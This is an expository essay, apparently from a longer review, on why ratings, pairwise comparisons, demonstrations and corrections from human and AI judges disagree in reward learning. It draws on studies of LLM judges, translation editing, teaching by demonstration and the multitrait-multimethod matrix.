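The simplest reason ratings and comparisons can conflict is that rating scales are coarse, and AI judges can be used to study this without variation between people. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had language models score replies separately on a five-point scale and also compare them in pairs. They counted a conflict when the reply with the higher score lost the comparison, or when only one of the two methods produced a tie. Conflicts affected 23% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B, 28% for GPT-4o and 37% for a small Llama model.

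They then used a 100-point scale and averaged all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, instead of taking the judge's most likely score. Conflicts fell to 15% for Llama-3.1-70B but only to 23% for GPT-4o. Coarse scoring therefore explains some of the conflicts, but many remain unexplained. These judges are much weaker than current ones.

Even on a fine scale, a judge can give equal ratings to replies that differ in quality, and a direct comparison can reveal the difference. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes 7,000 pairs of replies that GPT-5 scored separately from 0 to 100 and also compared directly. In 3,662 pairs, the scores were equal although the study's reference standard favoured one reply. The direct comparison chose one reply in 97.9% of these cases and was 78.5% accurate.

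People also use rating scales differently. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, asked eight people to rate clips of simulated robots and let them choose how many levels to use. They used between 4 and 12, and some put only one clip in a level. They also often gave different ratings to clips that earned similar rewards in the simulator, either by mistake or because they cared about something the simulator's reward left out. The painting experts all had five levels and saw reference paintings for each, but their average scores still ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of cases, and another in 81%.

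Differences like these can reverse a preference when developers pool ratings. Suppose a strict annotator would give reply A a 4 and reply B a 3, while a generous one would give them 7 and 6. Both prefer A, but if only the strict annotator rates A and only the generous one rates B, the ratings favour B by 6 to 4. Bansal and colleagues assigned each reply to workers separately, so some of the conflicts they found could have arisen this way. Comparisons avoid the problem because each person sees both replies.

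The robot study's training method, R4, reduces the problem by using only the order of the ratings. It takes one clip from each level, ranks the clips by their predicted reward, and penalizes the squared difference between each clip's rank and its level. Robots trained this way on the human ratings learned significantly faster than robots trained with an earlier method that ties each level to a fixed band of rewards. But Kharyal and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each participant, so they didn't test R4 on a mix of strict and generous people's ratings.

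A rating can also change depending on what else is on the screen. In another test, Bansal and colleagues showed people both replies at once and asked them to score each from 1 to 7. The winners implied by these scores differed from those implied by the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, about as often as the winners from comparisons had. This might be a contrast effect, in which a decent reply looks worse beside an excellent one. But the researchers don't report how often a second set of separate ratings would have disagreed with the first, and that figure could also be high because so many ties are possible.

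Raters' standards can also shift over time. When a robot is learning, a clip that seemed good in the first hour may look poor in the third. R4 allows for this by letting the rating levels change during training.

People may also pay attention to different qualities when they compare replies than when they rate them. Bansal and colleagues asked some annotators to explain their answers. One task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question using the word "peeling" and following several strict rules, and neither reply succeeded. Two of the three people who compared the replies preferred the second. One of them said it "manages to make a riddle out of it", while the first was "kind of boring". Those who rated each reply on its own gave the first a 4 and the second a 2, mostly because the second broke more of the rules.

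A shift like this would undermine the idea of a single set of weights, but this is only one example, and the explanations came from different people. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the shift. According to its abstract, people rate denser replies higher and favour accuracy when they compare replies, but in this example the denser reply won the comparison and was rated lower.

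Other evidence on the direction of the difference is mixed. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier findings that both people and AI judges favour superficial traits, such as length and tone, more in comparisons than in separate ratings. Bansal and colleagues found no such preference for length, as the replies people chose and those they rejected both averaged 49.5 words. The evaluability hypothesis suggests that comparisons favour superficial traits less than ratings do when factual errors are hard to spot in a single reply.

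### Measuring reliability first

Few of these studies establish how reliable each method is before testing whether the methods agree. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), a study of text and speech, shows how to do this. The researchers took 100 prompts with two chatbot replies each, turned the replies into audio with a speech program, and randomly assigned people to read or hear them. Everyone rated each reply from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number, then picked a winner or declared a tie. The study varied the medium and kept the kind of feedback the same, but its design would also work for testing whether ratings and comparisons agree.

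The researchers first measured reliability, the share of variation in scores that comes from the replies rather than from the raters or chance. For a single rater it was 0.241 for text and 0.312 for audio, which is poor. Averaging about nine raters raised it to 0.738 and 0.806. They then compared the averages and found that text and audio raters favoured the same reply for just 53 of the 100 prompts.

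Even if the two groups had shared the same preferences, random error would have limited the correlation between their averages to √(0.738 × 0.806), or 0.77, based on the reliability of each group's scores. If scores were normally distributed and the gap between two replies had that same correlation, the groups would pick the same winner about 78% of the time, far more than the actual 53%. However, these reliabilities are for scores of single replies. The gap between two replies to the same prompt is usually less reliable, because some prompts get higher scores than others whichever reply people see. Random error might therefore explain more of the low agreement than the reliabilities suggest.

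Two further results are harder to attribute to error. Broukhim and colleagues found that audio had no consistent overall effect on which reply people favoured, but that it shifted their preferences in opposite directions for different prompts. Their statistical model, which allowed for noise in individual ratings, fitted the data significantly better when the effect of the medium could vary by prompt.

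Of the 100 prompts, 40 made sense only with earlier conversation. The preferred reply changed between text and audio for 68% of these and for 35% of the 60 that stood alone. Random error can raise the rate of change to 50%, the rate expected if both groups of raters chose at random, but not reliably beyond it. The 68% rate therefore suggests that hearing the replies reversed many preferences, although the evidence from only 40 prompts is modest.

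The study also gives some evidence of how ratings relate to choices, since each person gave both. When people declared a tie, their scores for the two replies differed by three or four points on average, for both text and audio, so their answers were broadly consistent. When they named a winner, the average gap was 41.7 points for text and 27.9 for audio. The same difference in ratings therefore corresponded to a different strength of choice for text and audio, and a developer who used text responses to work out how to convert ratings into comparisons would get the wrong answer for the same words spoken aloud.

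## Whether demonstrations and corrections agree with judgments

Demonstrations and corrections require a person to produce something. If they implied the same preferences as that person's ratings and comparisons, that would be stronger evidence of a single latent reward than agreement between ratings and comparisons alone.

### Why people may not produce what they prefer

People can often recognise a good result that they couldn't produce. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) note that robot arms with many joints are hard to control, and that habits and biases can distort demonstrations even when the controls are easy. They therefore use demonstrations to estimate the reward roughly, then refine the estimate with comparisons. Their method uses a separate β for demonstrations but fits one set of reward weights to all the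 feedback, so it would partly treat a consistent habit as a preference.

A demonstrator who knows that a system is learning from her may also try to teach it, perhaps by exaggerating whatever she most wants it to learn.

Corrections are also harder to interpret because they start from an existing draft. People who price a bet seem to start from the prize and adjust too little, and an editor may similarly keep too much of a draft. The annotator who deletes the false assurance from reply B might leave its sympathetic opening just because it was there. If she had started from reply A, she might have added one kind sentence and stopped. The two corrected replies would differ in warmth even though her values were the same. Editing also takes effort, so the parts she leaves alone are weak evidence of what she likes.

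### Driving a car and riding in one

A self-driving car could learn from its owner's driving, on the assumption that aggressive drivers want aggressive cars. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), Basu, Yang and colleagues tested this assumption with 15 students. The students first drove 9.6 miles of simulated expressway and city streets. In a later session, they rode as passengers while the simulator drove four stretches of road in each of four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own.

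The students did not know that their own driving was included. The researchers changed the scenery, shuffled the order and smoothed out jitters caused by the simulator's sensitive steering. After each stretch, the students rated every style for everyday use and for similarity to their own driving. The researchers scored how defensive each style was, using measures such as the distance to the car in front and the speed of turns.

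On average, the students preferred significantly more defensive driving than their own (p = 0.012). The defensiveness they preferred in a car correlated at 0.86 with how defensively they believed they drove, but that belief correlated at only 0.40 with how they had actually driven. Between 46% and 67% of them failed to identify their own style, depending on the stretch. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car that drives the way they think they drive.

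The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Six of the 15 students never preferred another style to their own. The difference was significant on only two of the four stretches, and on a third the students tended to prefer driving that was less defensive than theirs. The significance test treats about 60 ratings as independent, although they came from 15 people. The 0.86 may partly reflect students liking to think that they drove in the way they had enjoyed.

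*Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (Galoustian, 2021) describes a survey of 352 people by Florida Atlantic University researchers. Among respondents who trusted the technology, the researchers found no significant difference between how aggressively people said they drove and how aggressively they wanted a self-driving car to drive. This result is compatible with Basu and colleagues' conclusion, though it seems at first to contradict it, because the survey asked people to describe their own driving.

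It isn't clear that the students valued different things as drivers and as passengers. The simulator gave no sense of motion and its brakes were awkward, so some may have driven more aggressively than they meant to. In that case, the demonstrations measured the right preference badly. Or the students may have wanted more caution when someone else was in control, a preference that an earlier study cited by Basu and colleagues found. In that case, the demonstrations accurately showed how they liked to drive, which differed from how they liked to be driven.

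Researchers could help separate these explanations by asking the same students to drive again, this time as they would want a car to drive them. If the students drove in the style they had preferred as passengers, they already had the skill in the first session but were not asked to drive that way. If they tried and still drove aggressively, habit or poor control would be more likely.

### Human writing against model writing

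Skill matters more as models improve, because a person's best attempt may no longer be the best text available. In WMT, a series of machine translation competitions, annotators mark errors in both the competing systems' translations and the human reference translations. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) found that the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year it came second for Japanese to Chinese and eighth for English to Spanish, while the two references for English to German came sixth and ninth.

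Annotators found errors in 19% to 87% of the reference segments, depending on the language pair. The English-Spanish reference had the lowest rate but still came eighth, so even a fairly clean human translation can rank below several systems. A model that imitated these references would learn to produce translations that annotators judge worse than the best available.

The type of error helps to show why demonstrations and judgments disagree. A translator who gets a name wrong would presumably fix it once someone pointed it out, so her demonstration was a poor measure of a value she shares with the annotator. But she might defend a style that the annotator dislikes. The errors that Kim and colleagues list as checkable against the source, such as wrong names and added content, make up a median of 38% of the errors in the references. The rest include style problems and less specific mistranslations.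 However, the translators and the annotators were different people, so the rankings can't show whether a translator would prefer a system's version to her own.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers, nearly all of them students or graduates of leading US creative writing programmes, to write passages in the styles of acclaimed authors. Three language models did the same task. The same writers then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. They preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases when the models had only a prompt, but preferred the AI passage in 62% of cases after the researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's complete works.

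The writers had accepted the goal of imitating an author and judged the imitations blind, so the most natural explanation for the second result is that they could recognise a better imitation than they could write. However, the percentages describe the group, and some writers may have preferred human work throughout.

The 131 lay judges consistently preferred the AI passages, including those from models that were only prompted. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), which appears to draw on the same writers, adds 516 general readers. When the AI text came from prompted models, the trained readers favoured the human text for quality by odds of about eight to one, while the general readers leaned towards the AI text. The trained readers agreed with one another moderately (a kappa of 0.41), and the general readers hardly at all (0.08).

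When developers pay skilled writers for demonstrations and ordinary annotators for comparisons, the two kinds of feedback could conflict because the two groups want different things. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay judges mostly explained their choices by flow and clarity, while writers discussed narrative voice and characters' inner lives.

A blind judgment isn't necessarily the better measure of someone's values either, because people who care who wrote a text can't express that in a blind comparison. When the researchers interviewed 21 of the writers and told them that they had preferred AI text, many came to see the purpose of writing as more about process and intention than about the quality of the result.

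A developer could test whether an annotator's demonstrations match her judgments by mixing one of her old replies with model replies and asking her to pick the best. Suppose she picks a model's reply. If she writes something similar to it when given more time or help, her original demonstration was a poor measure of a preference she already had. If she has the skill to write such a reply and still writes differently, she may want different things from herself and from a machine.

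### Showing a task instead of doing it

Demonstrators with plenty of skill can still mislead a system that misunderstands their purpose. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, whose experiments date from 2016, model the difference between doing a task and showing someone how to do it. A person who is only doing the task follows the usual exponential choice rule. An observer who sees demonstration d uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each reward R is. A teacher anticipates this and favours demonstrations that would lead the observer to the right reward:

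P(showing d) = P(R | d)^α / Σ P(R | d′)^α

The sum covers every demonstration d′ she could give, and α expresses how hard she tries to be informative.

For example, suppose an annotator cares only about accuracy and could write either of two fully accurate replies, one warm and one cold. Both have a reward of 3 for her. Someone who also valued warmth would assign 3 to the warm reply and 1 to the cold one. With β = 1, the first annotator would write each reply half the time if she were just doing the job, while the second would write the cold one only 12% of the time. An observer who starts with even odds should therefore be 81% confident that the writer cares only about accuracy after seeing a cold reply, and 36% confident after seeing a warm one. With α = 1, the first annotator will write the cold reply 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.36) = 69% of the time if she is teaching.

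Under the exponential rule, choosing the cold reply 69% of the time implies that its reward is 0.8 higher. A system built on the assumption that she is only doing the job will therefore infer that she dislikes warmth, when she is actually indifferent to it and was trying to make that clear.

Ho and colleagues tested the model with simple grid games. In the first, 59 people moved to one of three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching it, and others earned one if a partner who watched their moves did well. People showing the task to a partner took the more revealing route in an average of 1.82 out of 3 rounds per goal, compared with 1.05 for people just doing the task.

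In the second game, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour was either safe or lost them points. Those who were showing wandered over the safe colours and doubled back, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. Both groups scored about the same, because detours over safe tiles lost no points, but their demonstrations revealed different things about the reward.

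Demonstrations can be more useful when people intend to teach. A standard inverse RL algorithm learned the true reward better from people showing how to do a task than from people just doing it, although it had no model of teaching. But Ho and colleagues had restricted the algorithm to rewards of zero or less for every tile except the goal. Without that restriction, it might have inferred that people enjoy walking in circles on orange tiles, much as the system in the example inferred a dislike of warmth.

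People don't always change their behaviour when they teach. In *Show or Tell?* (2020), most people who taught by demonstration played for the highest score, and their scores didn't differ significantly from those of people playing alone. Scores were also similar in the tile game, so similar scores don't rule out teaching, but the researchers found no clear teaching strategy in the rounds where demonstrators scored below the maximum.

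A developer could measure how the intent to teach affects demonstrations by telling a random half of the demonstrators that a system will learn from their work and telling the others only to do the job well. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups have different values, so a systematic difference between their demonstrations would come from the intent to teach.

### Praise as a message

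People's intent to teach can also affect their ratings. A reinforcement learner treats a high rating as a reward to accumulate, but the person may mean only "that was the right move". To tell these apart, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, had 39 people train cartoon dogs to follow a path into a house without entering a garden. Each dog made one move, and people responded on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats.

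If a trainer praises every step towards the house but doesn't punish steps away from it enough, a dog that wants as much praise as possible will walk up and down the path forever. Of the 39 people, 36 gave feedback that created at least one such loop, though this count depends partly on their own views of which combinations of rewards and punishments a dog would like. One loop went most of the way along the path and back through the garden. People's feedback for this loop added up to +1.20 on average, on a scale where a shock counted as −1 and treats as +1.

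The trainers also differed in what they meant by a reward. One group of 15 broadly rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another group of 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. The loops were about as common when the slider offered only physical rewards and punishments as when it offered only verbal ones. In later experiments, people trained simulated dogs that learned from feedback during training, and Ho and colleagues again found a strong tendency to use the feedback as a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the same thing.

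This can make ratings and demonstrations conflict for reasons unrelated to values. If one of these trainers led a dog along the path herself, her demonstration would end at the house, but maximising the sum of her ratings would keep the dog pacing up and down outside. The evidence suggests that the ratings were misread, because the trainers knew that the goal was to get the dog indoors, and a learner that treated their feedback as a message could have learned the route. The problem applies to step-by-step ratings of robots or software agents, but not to ratings of a single complete reply, because there is no later step at which to earn the praise again.

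### Ratings and edits of the same translations

The most direct evidence on corrections comes from translation, where researchers have collected ratings and edits of the same sentences. For *MLQE-PE*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) had professional translators rate machine translations from 0 to 100, with six ratings per sentence in the test data. Other people corrected the same translations without seeing the ratings. The researchers measured each correction by its edit rate, which is roughly the number of changes per word (*TransQuest*, 2020).

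If people edit bad translations more heavily, ratings and edit rates should have a strong negative correlation:

| Language pair | Average rating | Average edit rate | Correlation between sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian to English | 69.2 | 0.24 | −0.76 |
| Pashto to English | 53.5 | 0.53 | −0.71 |
| Estonian to English | 60.1 | 0.29 | −0.61 |
| Nepali to English | 36.5 | 0.66 | −0.54 |
| Khmer to English | 46.6 | 0.65 | −0.49 |
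| English to German | 82.6 | 0.18 | −0.42 |
| English to Czech | 66.9 | 0.26 | −0.41 |
| Sinhala to English | 51.4 | 0.59 | −0.29 |
| English to Chinese | 62.9 | 0.23 | −0.21 |
| English to Japanese | 68.0 | 0.36 | −0.14 |

The two measures agree well about which language pairs have better translations, with a correlation of about −0.90 between the averages in the table. Within a language pair, they often disagree about which sentences are translated better.

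Random error can't explain the weakest results. If the Japanese ratings had a reliability of 0.8, then under the attenuation formula, random error could reduce a perfect correlation to 0.14 only if the edits had a reliability of about 0.02, which would make them almost pure noise. A narrow range of quality can also weaken a correlation, and Fomicheva and colleagues note that most of the German translations were good, with little variation.

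A more basic limitation is that the edit rate ignores how serious an error is. In one Chinese translation, a man in a cage enjoys rubbing a rusted pub instead of rusted bars. The translators gave it 33 out of 100, but the editor had little to change, so the edit rate was 0.33. Another translation was stiff but faithful and got 73, but its editor rewrote it to read more naturally, for an edit rate of 1.

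In the pub example, the rating and the correction reflect the same value. The raters penalized the wrong word and the editor replaced it, so they seem to disagree only when the changes are counted. The stiff translation is harder to interpret. The editor might care more about fluency than the raters did, or they might all have wanted a smoother sentence, with the raters following a scale on which any translation that closely preserved the meaning scored 70 to 90.

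The weak correlations therefore suggest that the amount of editing is a poor measure of quality. They matter less for reward learning, which usually assumes only that the corrected version is better than the original. To test that assumption, researchers would need raters to score both versions without knowing which was which. If correcting severe errors raised ratings a lot, even when the edits were small, the two kinds of feedback would agree. If heavy rewriting left ratings about the same, the editors probably cared about something that the raters didn't. *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs* (2024) describes a dataset that researchers could use, from the 2023 WMT competition, with ratings for 17 language pairs and edits for 14.

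When an error is obvious, people almost always prefer the version without it. Kim and colleagues took human-edited translations and deliberately damaged them, for example by reversing a statement's meaning or replacing a name. Native speakers then chose between clean and damaged versions of 300 items in each of three language pairs. They preferred the clean version 99.8% of the time, and the remaining cases were ties. Nearly everyone would therefore endorse a correction that undid the damage. Anchoring is more likely to affect what an editor leaves alone, and this test can't detect it because the two versions were otherwise the same. Randomly assigning editors different drafts to correct would reveal it. If the finished texts kept the tone of the drafts they started from, that tone would be poor evidence of the editors' taste.

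Physical corrections to robots also have this problem, and the people making them may lack skill. *ROVE* recorded clumsy interventions on humanoid robots, for example. Someone who pushes a robot's arm down to keep a cup near the table may also tilt the cup by accident, and a system could treat the tilt as a preference. To check, people could rate replays of the original and corrected movements without knowing which was which. If an operator rejected her own accidental tilt, her correction was a poor measure of her preference, but if she approved of it, the system was right to learn from it.

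### Fixing the error but losing the comparison

Users often correct a chatbot by telling it what went wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether such complaints help by having language models revise flawed answers with and without the feedback. In one set of tests, Gemini 3 Flash inserted errors into good answers and wrote the complaints. It was also the larger of the two main models that revised the answers. The other set used real users' complaints from recorded conversations.

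The researchers then gave a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, each revision together with the complaint and had it judge whether the problem was gone. The model also compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint.

| Feedback and revising model | Fixed with feedback | Fixed without | Preferred revision with feedback | Preferred revision without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 95.6% | 86.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
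| Planted errors, smaller model | 78–81% | 43–49% | 51.2% | 34.3% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 89% | 70% | 32.5% | 55.4% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 53% | 26% | 35.0% | 51.8% |

(The remaining comparisons were ties, and the paper gives two sets of figures for how often the smaller model fixed planted errors.)

Revisions made with feedback fixed more problems in all four settings, but the judge preferred the revisions made without it in three of them. Some of those choices were reasonable, because both revisions might have fixed the problem and the one without feedback might have been better in other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked at cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem. For the larger model, the judge preferred that revision in 54.6% of 205 cases with planted errors and 34.0% of 215 cases with real complaints.

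The most likely explanation for the result with planted errors is that the judge missed many of them. In a simpler test, when it compared an original answer with a damaged copy, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. Two separate revisions differ in many ways, which makes a single wrong detail easier to miss. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that feedback led to more changes in content relative to style, and they argue that the judge is biased towards polish.

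The results for real complaints are less certain. When people checked a sample of the judge's decisions about whether a revision had fixed the problem, agreement was high for planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but low for real complaints (0.24), so some revisions counted as fixes may not have fixed the problem. A user might also object to something that other people would accept, although the researchers used a language model to filter out complaints that seemed to be matters of taste.

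No people judged the pairs in the main experiments, so the results don't show that human comparisons conflict with human corrections. The researchers tried a small human version and found it very difficult because the answers were long and covered many specialised subjects. A better test would have subject experts compare the revisions, then show them the complaint and let them choose again. Those who switched to the corrected answer would probably have missed the error the first time, while those who understood the complaint and still preferred the other answer would be giving the error less weight than the user did.

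## Whether feedback can tell one value from another

An annotator may favour long, fluent replies in both her ratings and her comparisons, so agreement between the two doesn't show that either measures accuracy. Features like length and fluency can predict a good deal of feedback. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested predictors that use only the surface form of two texts and can't check the content. Across five public datasets, the predictors matched 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. RewardBench's designers tried to control for length by making the better reply no longer than the worse one, but as a result, picking the shorter reply gives the right answer on 59.7% of pairs. A reward model could therefore agree with these labels fairly often without measuring quality, although the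 MT-Bench result doesn't prove that the human voters went by appearances, since good replies may also look different from bad ones.

Developers need agreement between methods, but they also need discriminant validity, which means that measures of different things can give different results. For example, a measure of accuracy should agree more closely with another measure of accuracy than with a measure of warmth.

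Campbell and Fiske give an example of a test that failed this requirement. In the 1930s, the psychologist Robert Thorndike compared a test of social intelligence with one of general mental alertness. In the part of his data that they reprint, three sections of the social test correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but with sections of the mental alertness test at 0.29 to 0.48. The social test therefore wasn't measuring a separate kind of intelligence.

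### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

A researcher can check for both kinds of validity at once by measuring several qualities, each by several methods, and putting all the correlations in one table. Campbell and Fiske call this table a multitrait-multimethod matrix, where a trait is any quality the researcher wants to measure. The two scores in each correlation can share a trait, a method, both or neither. Correlations between scores that share both are reliabilities, and the researcher compares the other three types.

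Campbell and Fiske set out four criteria:

1. Scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate clearly above zero.
2. They should correlate more highly than scores that share neither trait nor method.
3. They should also correlate more highly than scores for different traits from the same method.
4. The pattern of correlations among the traits should be the same whichever methods the researcher uses. If honesty goes with courtesy more than with poise in one part of the table, it should do so everywhere.

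The first criterion tests convergent validity, and the other three test discriminant validity. In *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Trochim compares interpreting the table to reading an X-ray, since both take judgment, and says a measure can be fairly sound without meeting every criterion.

The third criterion sounds undemanding, but most of the studies that Campbell and Fiske collected failed it. The data on schoolchildren that gave the correlation for "school drive" also covered courtesy, honesty and poise:

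| Scores compared | Correlations |
|---|---|
| Different traits, both from classmates' ratings | 0.63 to 0.78 |
| Same trait, from classmates' ratings and a word-association test | 0.10 to 0.16 |
| Different traits, one from the ratings and one from the test | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Children's honesty ratings predicted their school drive ratings very well, but their honesty scores on the association test very poorly. Only school drive met the second criterion. On average, scores for the same trait from different methods correlated at 0.13, compared with 0.10 for scores that shared neither trait nor method.

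Some of this is because the association test was unreliable. Correcting for random error raises the correlations for the same trait to between 0.18 and 0.28. But it also raises the correlations among the classmates' ratings to between 0.80 and 0.92, so the ratings hardly distinguished the four traits. The classmates may mostly have reported how much they liked each child.

### A matrix for accuracy and warmth

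Suppose an annotator judges many replies for accuracy and for warmth, first by rating them and later by comparing them. The comparisons also yield a score for each reply if it meets many others and the researcher counts its wins. Suppose too that 40% of the variance in every score comes from the trait, 30% from the method and 30% from random error:

score = √0.4 · trait + √0.3 · method + √0.3 · error

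Each component has a variance of 1. The method component might be the annotator's general impression of a reply when rating it, which raises or lowers both of the reply's ratings. Accurate replies are slightly more likely to be warm, so the two traits correlate at 0.2. The method components of ratings and comparisons are unrelated.

Only components that two scores have in common, or that correlate with each other, contribute to the correlation between the scores:

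- same trait, different method: 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.40
- different trait, same method: 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.38
- different trait, different method: 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.08

If the annotator repeats a task, the trait and method components stay the same and only the error changes, so the reliability is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.70. The full matrix, with reliabilities in brackets, is:

| | Accuracy, rated | Warmth, rated | Accuracy, compared | Warmth, compared |
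|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, rated | (0.70) | | | |
| Warmth, rated | 0.38 | (0.70) | | |
| Accuracy, compared | 0.40 | 0.08 | (0.70) | |
| Warmth, compared | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.38 | (0.70) |

The feedback easily meets the first two criteria, since 0.40 is well above both zero and 0.08. It barely meets the third, because accuracy scores from different methods correlate at 0.40, while accuracy and warmth ratings correlate at 0.38. With 100 replies, the standard error of a correlation of this size is about 0.08, so a real study couldn't detect that difference. The fourth criterion needs at least three traits, because two traits have only one correlation between them, which isn't enough to form a pattern.

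A developer who had only the ratings would see a correlation of 0.38 between accuracy and warmth and might conclude that accurate replies tend to be warm. The true correlation is about half that. With both methods, the developer can recover it by dividing 0.08 by 0.40, which gives 0.2. Subtracting 0.08 from 0.38 gives 0.30, the share of the variance that comes from the method. (Factor models with a separate term for each method estimate these shares when the numbers are less tidy.)

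Suppose the annotator likes long replies both when she rates them and when she compares them, so that the two method components correlate at 0.5. This adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to every correlation between ratings and comparisons. The correlation between scores for the same trait rises from 0.40 to 0.55, which looks like better agreement, although neither method measures the trait any better. The correlation between scores that share neither trait nor method also rises, from 0.08 to 0.23. The gap between the two correlations stays at 0.32, which is why Campbell and Fiske recommend looking at how far the same-trait correlation exceeds the other, and not at its size alone.

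### Two obstacles in reward learning

The matrix requires a score for each trait from each method, but a demonstration doesn't include any scores. When an annotator writes a reply to the frightened patient, her text doesn't directly show how accurate or warm she would find replies A and B. A researcher has to fit a reward to her demonstrations first and then use it to score the replies. Those scores depend on the choice set, the rationality coefficient and the learning algorithm as well as on what she wrote, so any of these may explain a disagreement with her ratings.

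The fitted reward is also a single number, whereas the matrix requires separate scores for accuracy and warmth. One solution is to ask the annotator for two sets of demonstrations, one as accurate as possible and one as warm as possible, and fit a reward to each. Another is to fit a reward with separate weights for accuracy and warmth, and treat the weights as her scores. It would be quicker to have other people rate her demonstrations on both, but those scores would be ratings, with any method variance that ratings have.

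Corrections are a little easier to use because the edits can show which quality the annotator was trying to improve, such as accuracy if they delete the false assurance or warmth if they add a kind sentence. But when an annotator leaves text unchanged, it is hard to tell whether they were satisfied with it or ran out of time.

The other obstacle concerns what the correlations range over. In the schoolchildren's data, each child is one case. Psychologists generally use the matrix to learn how people differ, whereas a developer training a single reward model mostly wants to know how replies differ. The two correlations can even have opposite signs. Suppose a generous annotator and a strict one both rate replies A and B:

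| | Reply A: accuracy | Reply A: warmth | Reply B: accuracy | Reply B: warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous annotator | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Strict annotator | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The generous annotator's scores average 4 for both accuracy and warmth, and the strict annotator's average 2 for both, so accuracy and warmth rise together across annotators. But reply A averages 4 for accuracy and 2 for warmth, and reply B averages 2 for accuracy and 4 for warmth, so across replies, one rises as the other falls. The correlation across annotators reflects only how generous each one is. A reward model has to learn the trade-off between replies.

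Correlations across people matter when a developer wants to know whether one annotator cares more about warmth than another. Ideally, the developer would compare how much weight each annotator gives to warmth in her ratings, which doesn't depend on how generously she rates overall. If annotators who give warmth a lot of weight in their ratings also write warm demonstrations, that is evidence that both kinds of feedback reflect the same personal value.

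*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the matrix to 56 benchmarks, using AI models as cases instead of people or replies, and correlates the benchmarks' rankings of those models. If two benchmarks that supposedly test different abilities rank the models in much the same order, they may both be measuring general capability. Averaging all the human ratings for each chatbot could create the same problem, because better chatbots tend to be better at most things.

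### Correlated ratings of AI text

A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression of something affects her scores for its separate qualities. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices correlated at 0.63. He thought this was too high to be the real correlation between the two, but Campbell and Fiske point out that common sense can't show whether the rating method raised it. Showing that requires measuring several traits by more than one method.

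A 1956 study by G. D. Mayo compared peer ratings of intelligence and effort with objective measures of both. Among 166 people, the peer ratings of the two traits correlated at 0.66, while the objective measures correlated at only 0.10. Rated intelligence correlated at 0.46 with both objective intelligence and objective effort, so peers apparently gave people credit for intelligence when they worked hard.

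AI developers often collect ratings of several qualities from the same person in one sitting. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, the dataset to which NVIDIA later added comparisons, had at least three annotators score each reply from 0 to 4 on five qualities. The table shows how the other four relate to helpfulness, and how well annotators agreed about each:

| Quality | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement between annotators (weighted kappa) |
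|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.943 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.181 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.060 | 0.548 |

Annotators can evidently keep some qualities apart, which is encouraging. As the last row shows, they agreed moderately well about which replies were wordy, but wordiness was almost unrelated to how helpful they found a reply, so length did not drive their helpfulness ratings. The correlation between the two was higher, at 0.256, in HelpSteer, the dataset's predecessor. The modest figure for coherence is harder to interpret because nearly all the replies were coherent (the average was 3.64 out of 4), which left little variation to measure.

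Correctness and helpfulness scores have a correlation of 0.943. Wang and colleagues explain that once all the replies are coherent, factual accuracy matters more to how helpful they are. This is reasonable because a wrong answer seldom helps anyone. But the correlation is higher than it should be if each score had its own random error. Annotators' agreement on helpfulness, measured by kappa, was 0.791. If kappa approximates the reliability of one annotator, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.92 for either quality. By the attenuation formula, two such averages with independent errors could then correlate at no more than about 0.92.

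This rough calculation suggests that the errors in the two scores are related. An annotator who misses a factual mistake will overrate the reply for both correctness and helpfulness, and so will one who likes the reply and scores it generously throughout. For a reward model that learns both scores, the second adds little to the first, because they share 89% of their variance (0.943²) and some of the remaining 11% is noise.

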